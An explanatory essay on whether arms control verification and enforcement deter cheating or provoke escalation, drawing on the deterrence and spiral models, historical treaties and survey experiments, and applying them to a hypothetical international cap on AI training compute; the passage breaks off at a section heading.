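# Do enforcement and verification powers in arms control deter cheating or provoke escalation?

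## What enforcement and verification powers are, and the two accounts of what they do

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit or give up certain weapons or military activities. No world government enforces these promises, so states usually also agree on how to check each other's compliance (verification), and sometimes on what will happen to a state that cheats (enforcement). Scholars of international relations disagree about whether these powers keep states within the rules or frighten them into the arming and hostility that arms control is meant to prevent.

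Suppose two rival states agree to cap the size of the artificial intelligence (AI) models they train, and the stronger state gains the right to inspect the other's data centres and to cut off its supply of advanced chips if it finds a violation. If the weaker state was tempted to exceed the cap in secret, it now risks discovery and the loss of chips on which much of its economy depends, so it may well comply. Seeing this, the stronger state has less reason to hurry its own work. But inspections also let the stronger state learn where its rival's computing sites are and what else runs there, and the power to cut off chips gives it a standing pretext for crippling an industry. A weaker state that never meant to cheat might therefore start to hide chips, or rush to finish a large model while it still can. The stronger state would then find the behaviour it had feared and punish it.

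### The basic terms

Verification means using inspections, sensors, records or intelligence to find out whether a state is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is what other states do, or threaten to do, when they find a violation, such as imposing sanctions, carrying out sabotage, using force or ending their own restraint. A treaty can provide for extensive verification but almost no enforcement.

Verification and enforcement work together to deter cheating, which means preventing it by making a state's expected loss from a violation greater than its expected gain. Verification provides the chance of detection, and enforcement provides the penalty. If a violation is worth 10 units to a state, the penalty is a loss of 30, and the chance of detection is one in two, then the expected loss is 15, which outweighs the gain. This calculation assumes that only cheats are punished. A state that expects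 punishment whatever it does gains nothing by complying, so a threat usually needs to come with an assurance, which is a promise not to punish a state that complies.

Coercion is a wider term than deterrence and covers any use of threats to change what another state does, whether to prevent an act or to force one. For example, a state might threaten another to deter it from building a forbidden data centre, or to force it to dismantle one it has already built. Escalation means responding to another state's move with more arming, more hostile measures or war. It need not involve violence. For example, a government might respond to a new round of sanctions by expelling inspectors and speeding up its training programme.

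In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. Inspection rights can have this effect, because knowing where a rival keeps its most valuable equipment helps a state both check compliance with a treaty and plan an attack.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

On the deterrence model, conflict starts when weakness tempts an expansionist state, one that arms for gain. Such a state looks for signs that others can't detect a violation or won't respond to it, and each unanswered breach makes the next look less risky. Concessions meant to calm it invite further demands. Safety therefore depends on inspections that detect cheating and penalties that the other side believes will be imposed. In 2023, members of the US House Armed Services Committee applied this reasoning to New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear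 weapons. They called its extension naive and argued, as the Federation of American Scientists reports in *The Aftermath*, that agreements which "cannot be enforced" do nothing for US security.

In the spiral model, conflict starts when threats frighten a state that wanted only security. Such a state may see a demand for inspection or a threatened penalty as preparation for an attack, or as an attempt to keep it permanently inferior. It may then arm, hide its activities or strike first. The state that made the threat believes it meant no harm, so it takes this reaction as proof of hostile aims and adds pressure, which confirms the other state's fears. On this account, restraint and reassurance make states safer, and a tougher penalty can cause the violation it was meant to prevent.

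In *Three Types of Spirals*, a teaching note that builds on Robert Jervis's book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself, and distinguishes three causes. The first, which he calls tragedy, can occur without any mistake. A government knows that its measures threaten a neighbour and expects a hostile reply, but sees no other way to make itself safe. The other two causes are blunders. In one, a government wrongly believes that threats generally make others compliant, so when punishment produces hostility it concludes that the punishment was too mild. In the other, a government misjudges what another state regards as vital, often because it does not see that it endangers that state. Van Evera's example is the US advance towards the Yalu river in 1950, when Washington failed to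 grasp that China saw a vital interest in keeping American forces away from its border.

Van Evera prefers to keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and to call the tragic kind "security dilemma" conflicts. The frightened state arms in both, so calling them all "spiral model" conflicts does little harm when the question is whether an enforcement or verification power provokes escalation. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a government can correct a false belief about its rival by studying the rival's interests, but study cannot remove a danger that both sides already see clearly.

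The models thus lead to opposite recommendations about the same power. Which one fits depends on conditions such as the aims of the state under threat, and outsiders often cannot tell whether that state seeks security or expansion.

### Who inspects and who punishes

The main arms control regimes divide enforcement and verification powers in several ways, unlike the imagined agreement on AI, which gives one rival both powers over the other.

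In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation it was the first arms control treaty between the two countries to add intrusive inspections and extensive data exchange to surveillance from a distance. The text, which the Reagan Library (1987) reproduces, gave each side 20 inspections a year of missile bases and support facilities for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. It also let each side watch the gates of one missile plant on the other's soil, at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna in Utah. Some thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk factory, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How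 Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

The INF Treaty's seventeen articles name no sanction for violations. Either party could call a meeting of a joint commission to resolve compliance questions, and either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The deterrent to cheating was therefore the risk that the other side would stop restraining itself.

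The Chemical Weapons Convention assigns inspections to an international body, the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Under Article IX, any member state may request a "challenge inspection" of any site in any other member state. The secretariat must pass the request to the suspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all members of the 41-state Executive Council vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. The inspected state must give inspectors access to establish the relevant facts, but it may shield installations and data unrelated to chemical weapons.

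The inspectors report their findings but do not punish violators. Punishment is left to the conference of member states, which under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a violator's rights and privileges, recommend collective measures to the members and, in particularly grave cases, bring the matter before the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material to make weapons, works on a larger scale, with about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Its governing board can report a state's non-compliance to the Security Council, which can order binding sanctions or authorise force, though any of its five permanent members can veto either. Punishment for a nuclear violation therefore depends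 on a political bargain among great powers, however good the inspectors' findings are.

The intelligence services of individual states back up all these bodies. Treaties call their satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means". The INF Treaty forbade each party to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them. For up to three years, it also let either side ask the other to open the roofs over certain long-range mobile missiles for observation within six hours of the request. The treaty allowed inspections for only 13 years, but national intelligence work continued after they ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes the later US finding that Russia had developed a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. In late 2018, the office that heads the US intelligence agencies published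 further details of the violation.

Who carries out inspections depends largely on how many parties a treaty has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's staff 47.4% of the time. They argue that two states can manage mutual inspection but hundreds of such pairings are hard to coordinate, and that a violator finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. However, all the clauses that protect national technical means come from bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI agreement that relied on national intelligence would need a protection that none of the multilateral treaties they examined contains.

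New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding cap on the two largest nuclear arsenals. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total. The limit on total launchers was there to prevent breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023, and the United States followed. The Federation of American Scientists notes that US officials, using only national technical means, still judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Moscow offered to keep to the central limits informally for another year, without verification. Washington gave no formal reply, as Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Russia's foreign minister then said that his country would respect the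 limits only as long as the United States did.

### What a cap on training runs would limit

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer passes a very large body of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a rule applies. The rule may be a ban or something milder, such as a duty to report.

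If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, then 10,000 chips running for thirty days perform about 10²⁵ operations. A thousand chips would need three hundred days to do the same. A state that wants to evade a threshold can therefore use fewer chips for longer. A smaller site is easier to hide, but the state gets its model later and has to keep the secret longer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for an international agreement because it believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart gives several reasons why training runs might be verifiable. The chips come from a supply chain with few sources, and developers usually gather them in large data centres, which inspectors can visit. Training on this scale also needs very fast connections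 among the chips and leaves patterns in power draw and network traffic that an outside monitor could learn to recognise. Proposed checks range from visiting inspectors to chips that report on their own activity.

But governments worry about capability, and MIRI calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for it. The most capable models tend to come from the largest runs, but better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so the models that fall under a fixed threshold get stronger every year. Developers may learn to spread one run over many small sites, and monitoring the large sites would give cheats a reason to try. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so it is hard to tell what a data centre is for from its equipment. Testing the models directly would avoid some of these difficulties, but MIRI judges that testers still can't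 keep up with AI capabilities.

Violations of older treaties were easier to identify. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding sarin establishes a violation, but an inspector who finds a cluster still has to judge what it is for. They add that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months and would force constant revision of the rules. A compute threshold replaces some of the inspector's judgement with a number, but each year compute becomes a slightly worse measure of what the rules are meant to control.

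### The position at the end of 2026

No binding agreement between states limits the size of training runs. The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the dialogue sets no such limit. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for human control of the technology. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no limit on training. The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and Donald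 Trump declared in the same period that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Wider efforts have also produced no binding rules. In a France-led declaration in November, a small group of governments and several AI companies committed to share information and give early warning of serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes the declaration as voluntary and non-binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the US nor the Chinese government has signed. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which concern the use of AI in combat rather than its training, ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding limits, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree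 to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Nobody has yet observed how a government behaves when foreign inspectors enter its data centres under such a cap, or when it faces a penalty for an oversized run. The evidence on AI consists mostly of formal models, proposals and analogies with older treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, for instance, set aside whether US–China relations would permit an AI treaty and ask only what inspections such a treaty would need. Chip supply is a partial exception, because the United States already uses a tool that could punish violations of a future cap. It restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, though VOA notes that it licenses some sales.

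## Why the same threat can deter one state and provoke another

There is no direct evidence from AI, so the choice between the deterrence model and the spiral model has to rest on theory, older conflicts and experiments. Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this choice in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), arguing that a threat's effect depends largely on what the state receiving it wants. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer by political scientists, summarizes his answer as "it depends", because firmness suits an expansionist rival and compromise suits one that seeks security.

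### Germany before 1914 and under Hitler

Jervis's contrasting cases both involve Germany. Before the First World War, Britain depended on imports and needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that such a navy could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest by the German army, whereas no British victory at sea could bring British troops nearer to Berlin.

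Jervis calls the British position half correct because Germany did build its ships against Britain, but the British often forgot that German colonies and trade were already "hostages for England to take", a phrase he quotes. According to Good Authority, Germany hoped the fleet would dissuade Britain from acting against German interests. Britain instead built more ships and moved closer to France.

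In the 1930s, British leaders relied on their beliefs about 1914. They thought Hitler wanted to correct limited, legitimate grievances and that a fairer settlement would satisfy him. At Munich in 1938, Neville Chamberlain conceded the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, and Hitler concluded that Britain would not fight for its allies. Jervis concludes that the policy "helped destroy Europe", although it was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a contented Germany.

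Neither case fits its model perfectly. In *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité* (1989), Jervis argues that threats would probably not have deterred Hitler either. He would have fought anyway unless opponents at home had overthrown him, though the Allies would have done better to confront him sooner. Munich is therefore good evidence that concessions can fail, but much weaker evidence that threats would have worked. Jervis thinks the aims of the Kaiser's Germany were more ambiguous than Hitler's, and notes that Fritz Fischer's research on its domestic politics makes successful conciliation look difficult or even improbable.

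Evidence that Germany wanted to expand before 1914 does not by itself refute the spiral model, because a government may want to conquer its neighbours out of fear of them. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, observes that a critic would also have to show that the wish for war did not come from insecurity.

### Why governments misread each other

If the effect of a threat depends on the rival's intentions, governments need a way to learn them, and the historical record is discouraging. British officials argued over German intentions before both world wars, with both sides drawing on much the same kind of evidence. In January 1907 the diplomat Eyre Crowe wrote a memorandum urging firmness towards Germany, while many liberals held that German motives were largely defensive. Thirty years later Churchill also urged firmness, against a government that again thought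 German aims were limited.

Fear and ambition produce similar behaviour, so a large arsenal may belong to an aggressor or to a frightened state that would disarm if others conciliated it. Governments tend to assume that their own good intentions are obvious. Jervis illustrates this with a 1949 US Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which should worry nobody except burglars, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of aggressive intent. A government that thinks this way about an AI agreement would treat a rival's reluctance to admit inspectors as proof that the rival planned to cheat.

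According to Jervis, some American officials reasoned in much the same way about the Baruch Plan of 1946, the first US proposal for nuclear disarmament, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority with power to punish violators. They thought the plan gave the Soviet Union adequate guarantees if it was arming from fear, so a refusal would reveal that it wanted expansion more than safety. Jervis writes that this assessment does not hold up in retrospect. A proposal can distinguish expansionist states from those that want only security if the second kind would accept it, but not otherwise. A Soviet government that wanted only security still had a reason to refuse the Baruch Plan, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place.

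MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's chapter, adds several conditions besides the target's intentions. One is whether the target regards itself as an aggressor. A state that knows it is probing for weakness will recognise a firm answer as a response to its own actions, but one that has convinced itself it is innocent will see an unprovoked attack. Another is whether the target's demands are legitimate, because giving way to a fair claim sets a narrower precedent than giving way to an unfair one. Concessions to strong states are riskier, since a strong state is more likely to believe that its threats produced them. They are riskier still if they help the state to take more later.

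For a compute threshold, these conditions favour opposite responses. A demand that the same ceiling apply to everyone is easy to defend as legitimate, which favours accommodation. But a state allowed larger runs might use the resulting models to speed up its next round of research. That would make the concession cumulative, which favours holding firm.

A government can also misjudge what would hurt a rival, even when it is right about the rival's aims. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis describes Theodore Roosevelt's threat to send troops to Cuba in 1903 if the factions in its civil conflict attacked American property. Both factions thought an American intervention would help them, so both began attacking the property. In the 1960s Washington worked hard to make its threats against North Vietnam believable, and North Vietnam believed them but preferred war to giving up reunification.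 Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 but thought they would make peace once Poland had fallen, and many Japanese leaders expected a short, limited war after Pearl Harbor. None of these threats failed because the target thought it was a complete bluff.

Even a calm, private warning can make a rival more hostile if it reveals a serious conflict of interest. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Robert Trager argues that a state which discovers such a conflict may decide that it can't reach its main aims within the existing relationship, and may then look for new allies, produce more arms, mobilise or strike first. Because a warning gives the other side time to prepare, a state that has resolved to act sometimes behaves like one that hasn't. A government that hears no threats from its rival therefore can't be sure that it is safe.

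### A worked example

A government that cannot identify its rival's aims must choose under uncertainty. The following numbers are invented only to show how that choice works.

Suppose the government thinks its rival is expansionist with probability *q*, and otherwise seeks security. A threat lowers the chance of escalation by *a* if the rival is expansionist and raises it by *b* if the rival seeks security. The expected reduction is *qa* and the expected increase is (1 − *q*)*b*. The threat helps on balance when *qa* is larger than (1 − *q*)*b*, which rearranges to

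*q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose that without a threat, an expansionist state escalates 60% of the time and a security-seeking state 10% of the time. The threat lowers the expansionist state's rate to 30%, so *a* is 0.3, and raises the security-seeking state's rate to 30%, so *b* is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4, so the threat is worth making if the government thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival is expansionist.

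| Probability that the rival is expansionist | Chance of escalation without the threat | Chance of escalation with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 30% |

Two officials who agree about how threats work can thus disagree about whether to make a threat if one puts *q* at 0.2 and the other at 0.6. Better intelligence about which rivals are expansionist would help both. If *q* is 0.5, threatening every rival lowers the chance of escalation by 5 percentage points, while threatening only the expansionist ones would lower it by 15.

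In this example, the threat also makes escalation less informative about the rival's aims. Suppose *q* is 0.4. If the rival escalates without being threatened, the probability that it is expansionist rises to 80%, because expansionist states account for 24 of the 30 percentage points of escalation. After a threat, both kinds of state escalate equally often, so the probability stays at 40%. The rates are exactly equal only because of the numbers chosen, but any threat that restrains expansionist states and alarms security-seeking ones makes their behaviour more alike. A hostile reply is therefore weaker evidence of expansionist aims when the government has made such a threat first.

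The calculation leaves out how bad each kind of escalation would be. If escalation by an expansionist state would do twice as much damage as escalation by a frightened one, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The values of *a* and *b* can also change. A believable promise not to punish a compliant state should lower *b*, and signals of restraint could change both. Nobody has measured either value for an AI agreement, and most of the remaining disputes in this literature are about what makes them large or small.

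### States that are both frightened and ambitious

The example sorts rivals into two kinds, and Glaser's main objection to Jervis's models is that many states belong to both. Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than safety. He treats greed and insecurity as separate traits, each a matter of degree, so a state can have either, both, or neither. The deterrence model describes a greedy state that feels secure, and the spiral model describes an insecure state that isn't greedy. Glaser thinks the most important case they omit is the state that is both greedy and insecure.

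A state that is both greedy and insecure is hard to deal with because concessions may encourage its greed, while threats add to its fear. Glaser notes that insecure states are less willing to compromise, use more confrontational tactics in a crisis, and have stronger incentives for preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows too strong. In *Fear factor*, a 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Glaser still gives deterrence as the standard prescription for a greedy rival but says the answer for an insecure one is not so simple.

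His solution is to consider what form the threat takes. A defending state can choose between offensive and defensive military strategies, and it can act alone or through arms control. In the worked example, suppose that one posture lowers the chance of escalation by 30 points by discouraging greed and raises it by 20 through fear, a net reduction of 10. A less menacing posture might lower it by only 25 points and raise it by 5, a net reduction of 20. The second posture is the better choice against a rival with both motives, even though it deters greed less.

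Glaser also distinguishes offensive forces that a state needs for its own protection from those it could do without. A rival that understands military matters will infer more hostility from the unnecessary ones. That inference may be wrong, because governments sometimes build such weapons as bargaining chips for arms control talks or because a domestic faction wanted them. By contrast, a state that adopts a purely defensive strategy gets most of the benefits of a cooperative policy even without a treaty.

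An exception arises when a state wants to force a change rather than prevent one. It may then deliberately make its rival less secure and offer relief in exchange for compliance. Enforcement often aims to force a change, such as making a violator dismantle something or readmit inspectors. The tactic depends on the rival believing that relief will follow.

Threats may also work through domestic politics. Jervis tends to describe a government as a mind that learns or fails to learn, but Glaser argues that its policy can also change when power shifts between groups within it. He cites the political scientist Jack Snyder's suggestion that conventional arms talks could help give civilians a larger role in Soviet defence policy. By the same logic, a punitive AI inspection regime might, without changing anyone's mind, strengthen officials who had always called the agreement a trap.

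### Whether attack is easier than defence

How much a state's arms frighten its neighbours depends partly on technology. Jervis (1978) concentrates on the offence–defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

He separates two effects of this balance. The first is on arms spending. The balance determines how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces that could attack. Suppose 50 cents is enough, and each state responds in that proportion. If one side spends an extra $100, the other adds $50, the first adds $25, and so on, until the increases die out at a total of about $200. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, the increases go from $100 to $120 to $144 and keep growing. The second effect is on timing. If attacking first gives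 a large advantage, even a government that wants peace may attack during a crisis, because waiting would be worse.

It also matters whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only security can protect itself without threatening others, and a state that buys offensive weapons gives others warning. Jervis combines this variable with whether offense or defense has the advantage, which produces four possible worlds.

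| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | The most dangerous world. States that want only safety arm as aggressors do, and crises reward the first strike. | Arms still alarm rivals, but states can often be safe at the same time. |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Peaceful states can show what they are by what they build, but aggression may still succeed. | The safest world. Aggressors reveal themselves and have little prospect of success. |

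In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", Robert Jervis argues that the danger of war depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. He thinks that for most of history states could not tell them apart, but defence had the advantage. Europe before 1914 came close to the more dangerous case, in which states cannot tell them apart and attack has the advantage. But he also argues that the technology of the time favoured defence. Europe's leaders did not understand this, so they raced to mobilise in the summer of 1914 as if the first blow would decide the war. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can therefore be as dangerous as a real advantage.

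The purpose of some nuclear weapons is easier to infer than that of others. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation or the other side's missiles in a first strike, so an observer can't infer its purpose from its existence. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not the main means of attacking other submarines, so each side could build as many as it wished without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Anti-submarine warfare did threaten that ability, but a peaceful state could give it up. Even here the distinction was imperfect, because a navy also hunts submarines to protect its shipping and needs to study the methods an enemy might use against its own submarines.

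Advanced chips are closer to the land-based missile. In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' example, the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. AI therefore belongs in the upper half of Jervis's table, at least until inspectors can reliably tell one use from another. Whether it belongs on the left or the right is less clear. If a lead in AI would let a state disable its rivals' defences, AI belongs on the left, where attack has the advantage, and a secret breakout would be terrifying. If rivals could catch up or protect themselves, it belongs on the right, and a violation would be serious but survivable.

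Jervis treats this vulnerability as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. He argues that states can wait for clear evidence before they respond if being cheated would do them little harm. Americans disagreed about how vulnerable they were in this sense when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would remain safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters warned that if the Russians built the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain". If governments had little time to respond to an AI breakout, they would be more likely to reason as the supporters did and act on suspicion. For Jervis the best arrangement is one in which a state loses little if another cheats but loses a great deal in the long run if the agreement collapses.

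Some scholars reject the idea that technology can ease the security dilemma this much. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers are always subject to the dilemma and that it nearly always leads them to compete. If he is right, no choice of inspection method or penalty will bring *b* to zero between the United States and China. A smaller *b* would still lower the threshold at which a threat does more good than harm, so there would still be reason to prefer less frightening forms of enforcement.

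### Why strong enforcement can delay an agreement

Enforcement can also make a deal harder to reach. States that want to cooperate usually have several possible deals to choose from, and each state prefers different terms. James Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a deal is easier to enforce when states expect it to bring benefits for many years, because they have more to lose by cheating. But each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for years.

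Suppose two states are negotiating a compute threshold. Each prefers its own version, which would be worth 2 units a year more to it than its rival's, but would lose 6 units through continued racing if it held out long enough to win. If both expect the agreement to collapse after two years, better terms are worth only 4 units, so settling makes sense. If strong enforcement would make the agreement last twenty years, better terms are worth 40 units. Both states may then hold out, each hoping the other will give in first, while their developers keep training larger models.

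States would have strong reasons to hold out for a favorable cap on training runs. A cap set just above the size of the leader's current runs could preserve the leader's advantage, while one that let others catch up would end it. More reliable penalties for breaking the cap would make either result seem more permanent. A trailing state might therefore resist an enforceable agreement for longer than a vague declaration, even if it fully intended to comply.

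This danger differs from a spiral because it can arise even when nobody feels threatened by the enforcement powers. It could still start a spiral, however. A government that sees its rival reject a strong agreement and continue training may conclude that the rival never wanted limits, when it only wanted better terms. Fearon's argument does not show that weak enforcement is preferable, since a quickly signed agreement is worth little if nobody keeps it. A fixed term with a date for renegotiation would lower the stakes of the first bargain, but it would also reduce deterrence somewhat, because cheating would put less future cooperation at risk.

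### Experiments on provocation

The theories so far mostly assume that governments weigh what they stand to lose. On that view, a threat that increases what a state would lose by resisting should always reduce its resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm, unless the threat also changes what the state believes. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether coercion can increase resolve directly. They argue that threats and attacks put a country's honour and its reputation for firmness at stake, so coercion increases both what the country would lose by fighting and what it would lose by backing down. If the loss from backing down grows more, the country becomes more determined to resist.

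The researchers recruited 1,761 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in February 2016, and registered their design and analysis in advance. Every participant read about a tense dispute over American military access to the East China Sea and was randomly assigned to one of five versions. The control group read nothing further. In the other four versions, China shot down an American plane, killing the pilot; a Chinese plane flew dangerously close to an American one and collided with it, killing the American pilot; a Chinese plane flew dangerously close but narrowly missed; or an American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm.

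The attack made people more willing to escalate. Support for using military force to assert US claims rose from 40% in the control group to 64%. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war with China rose from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept some military deaths rose from 27% to 38%. The researchers also varied whether the story described the United States as stronger or weaker than China in the region, and the attack's effects were six to ten times as large as the effect of that difference. If people were weighing costs, they should be more cautious when their country is likely to lose, so this result counts against simple deterrence almost as strongly as the rise in anger does.

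People might also reasonably become firmer after an attack because they have learned from it that China is more hostile than they thought. The comparison between the collision and the near miss tests this explanation, because the Chinese pilot behaved the same way in both stories and only chance decided whether the planes touched. Participants' views of Chinese intentions and capabilities did not differ detectably between the two versions, yet support for force was 46% after the near miss and 58% after the collision. Willingness to bear economic costs also rose, from 58% to 66%. The increases in tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

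Deaths seem to provoke people who blame them on another state's coercion. Not wanting a death to be in vain does not fully explain this reaction, because the storm also killed an American pilot on duty in the same dispute, and that death had no detectable effect on any of the four measures of resolve.

The experiment is less conclusive about why. After the attack and the collision, participants gave more weight to punishing China and to honouring the dead pilot, and less to avoiding war. The evidence of an effect on concern for the country's reputation was only suggestive. Dafoe and colleagues say more work is needed to separate honour, vengeance and reputation, motives that often lead to the same action.

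All the incidents in the experiment involved military planes, and most involved a death. None resembled a fine, a suspension of treaty rights or a refusal to sell chips. Verbal threats can provoke too. The researchers cite the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, when French demands for bribes from American diplomats caused an uproar in the United States, though this historical case has none of the experiment's controls. They conclude from a wider review of history that incidents provoke more when they are public, insulting, intentional and deadly, and when nobody apologises. If that is right, sabotage that killed engineers at a data centre would be far more dangerous than a private warning followed by a penalty the violator had already accepted in a treaty. No experiment described here tests such a penalty.

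In *The Psychology of Coercion Failure*, Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman argue, also from survey experiments, that threats set off reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that someone else is trying to take away. Unlike concern for reputation, reactance can arise when nobody is watching. A demand to stop a training run might therefore meet more resistance than an equal incentive that leaves the choice open.

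*Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma*, by Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, reports parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement. The experiments found signs of security-dilemma thinking among the public in both countries. Encouraging people to see a dispute as the other side does is a common remedy, but here it helped less than scholars had supposed and could even increase support for escalation. Taking a rival's perspective may make the rival look more dangerous as well as reveal its fears.

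Surveys of citizens are an uncertain guide to what leaders will do. A participant who endorses force on a questionnaire sends nobody to fight and loses nothing if the policy fails. Leaders have secret intelligence, advisers and private channels to the other side, and they can ignore an insult when responding would be unwise. They can also decide how much to tell the public about an incident, and describe it in ways that inflame or calm opinion. Public anger affects policy through elections in the United States and must do so by some other means in China, though Dafoe and colleagues report that a pilot study there gave results similar to their American ones.

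The theory of honour and reputation is meant to apply to leaders too. Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups responded more alike than scholars usually assume. This makes the surveys harder to dismiss altogether, but a 24-point rise in support for force does not imply a 24-point rise in the chance that a government will use it. Estimating *b* requires the change in that chance.

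### Arms races and war

If threats and armament frighten states into conflict, disputes between states in an arms race should become wars more often than other disputes. Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

The contrast between 82% and 4% is so large that it drew immediate criticism. Wallace had divided large wars into pairs of opponents and counted each pair as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his examples. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983, treating such cases differently and using another measure of military build-ups. He found that about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that most of the wars in his sample had not followed one.

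A second difficulty is that these studies start from disputes, so they leave out states that armed against each other without ever reaching one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005), instead studied pairs of states that historians already regarded as rivals, and compared periods with and without an arms race. The rivals were more likely to have disputes and wars during arms races. The link is therefore not just a product of how Wallace counted, though it is probably much weaker than his figures imply.

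This correlation still does not establish that the arms caused the wars. States arm because they expect to fight, and they are often right. If two governments foresee a war in five years and buy weapons in the meantime, the purchases will precede the war in every dataset without having caused it. Restricting the comparison to rivals reduces the problem, but rivals also arm fastest when they think war is closest. Dafoe and colleagues raise the same objection about provocations, because as any conflict deepens, some hostile act will come just before the fighting and look like its cause. To measure how much threats increase the danger, a researcher would need cases in which a state threatened its rival for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the rival already seemed. The chance collision in the survey imitates such a case, but real ones are hard to find because governments seldom arm at random.

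## How inspection deters cheating, and how much of it is needed

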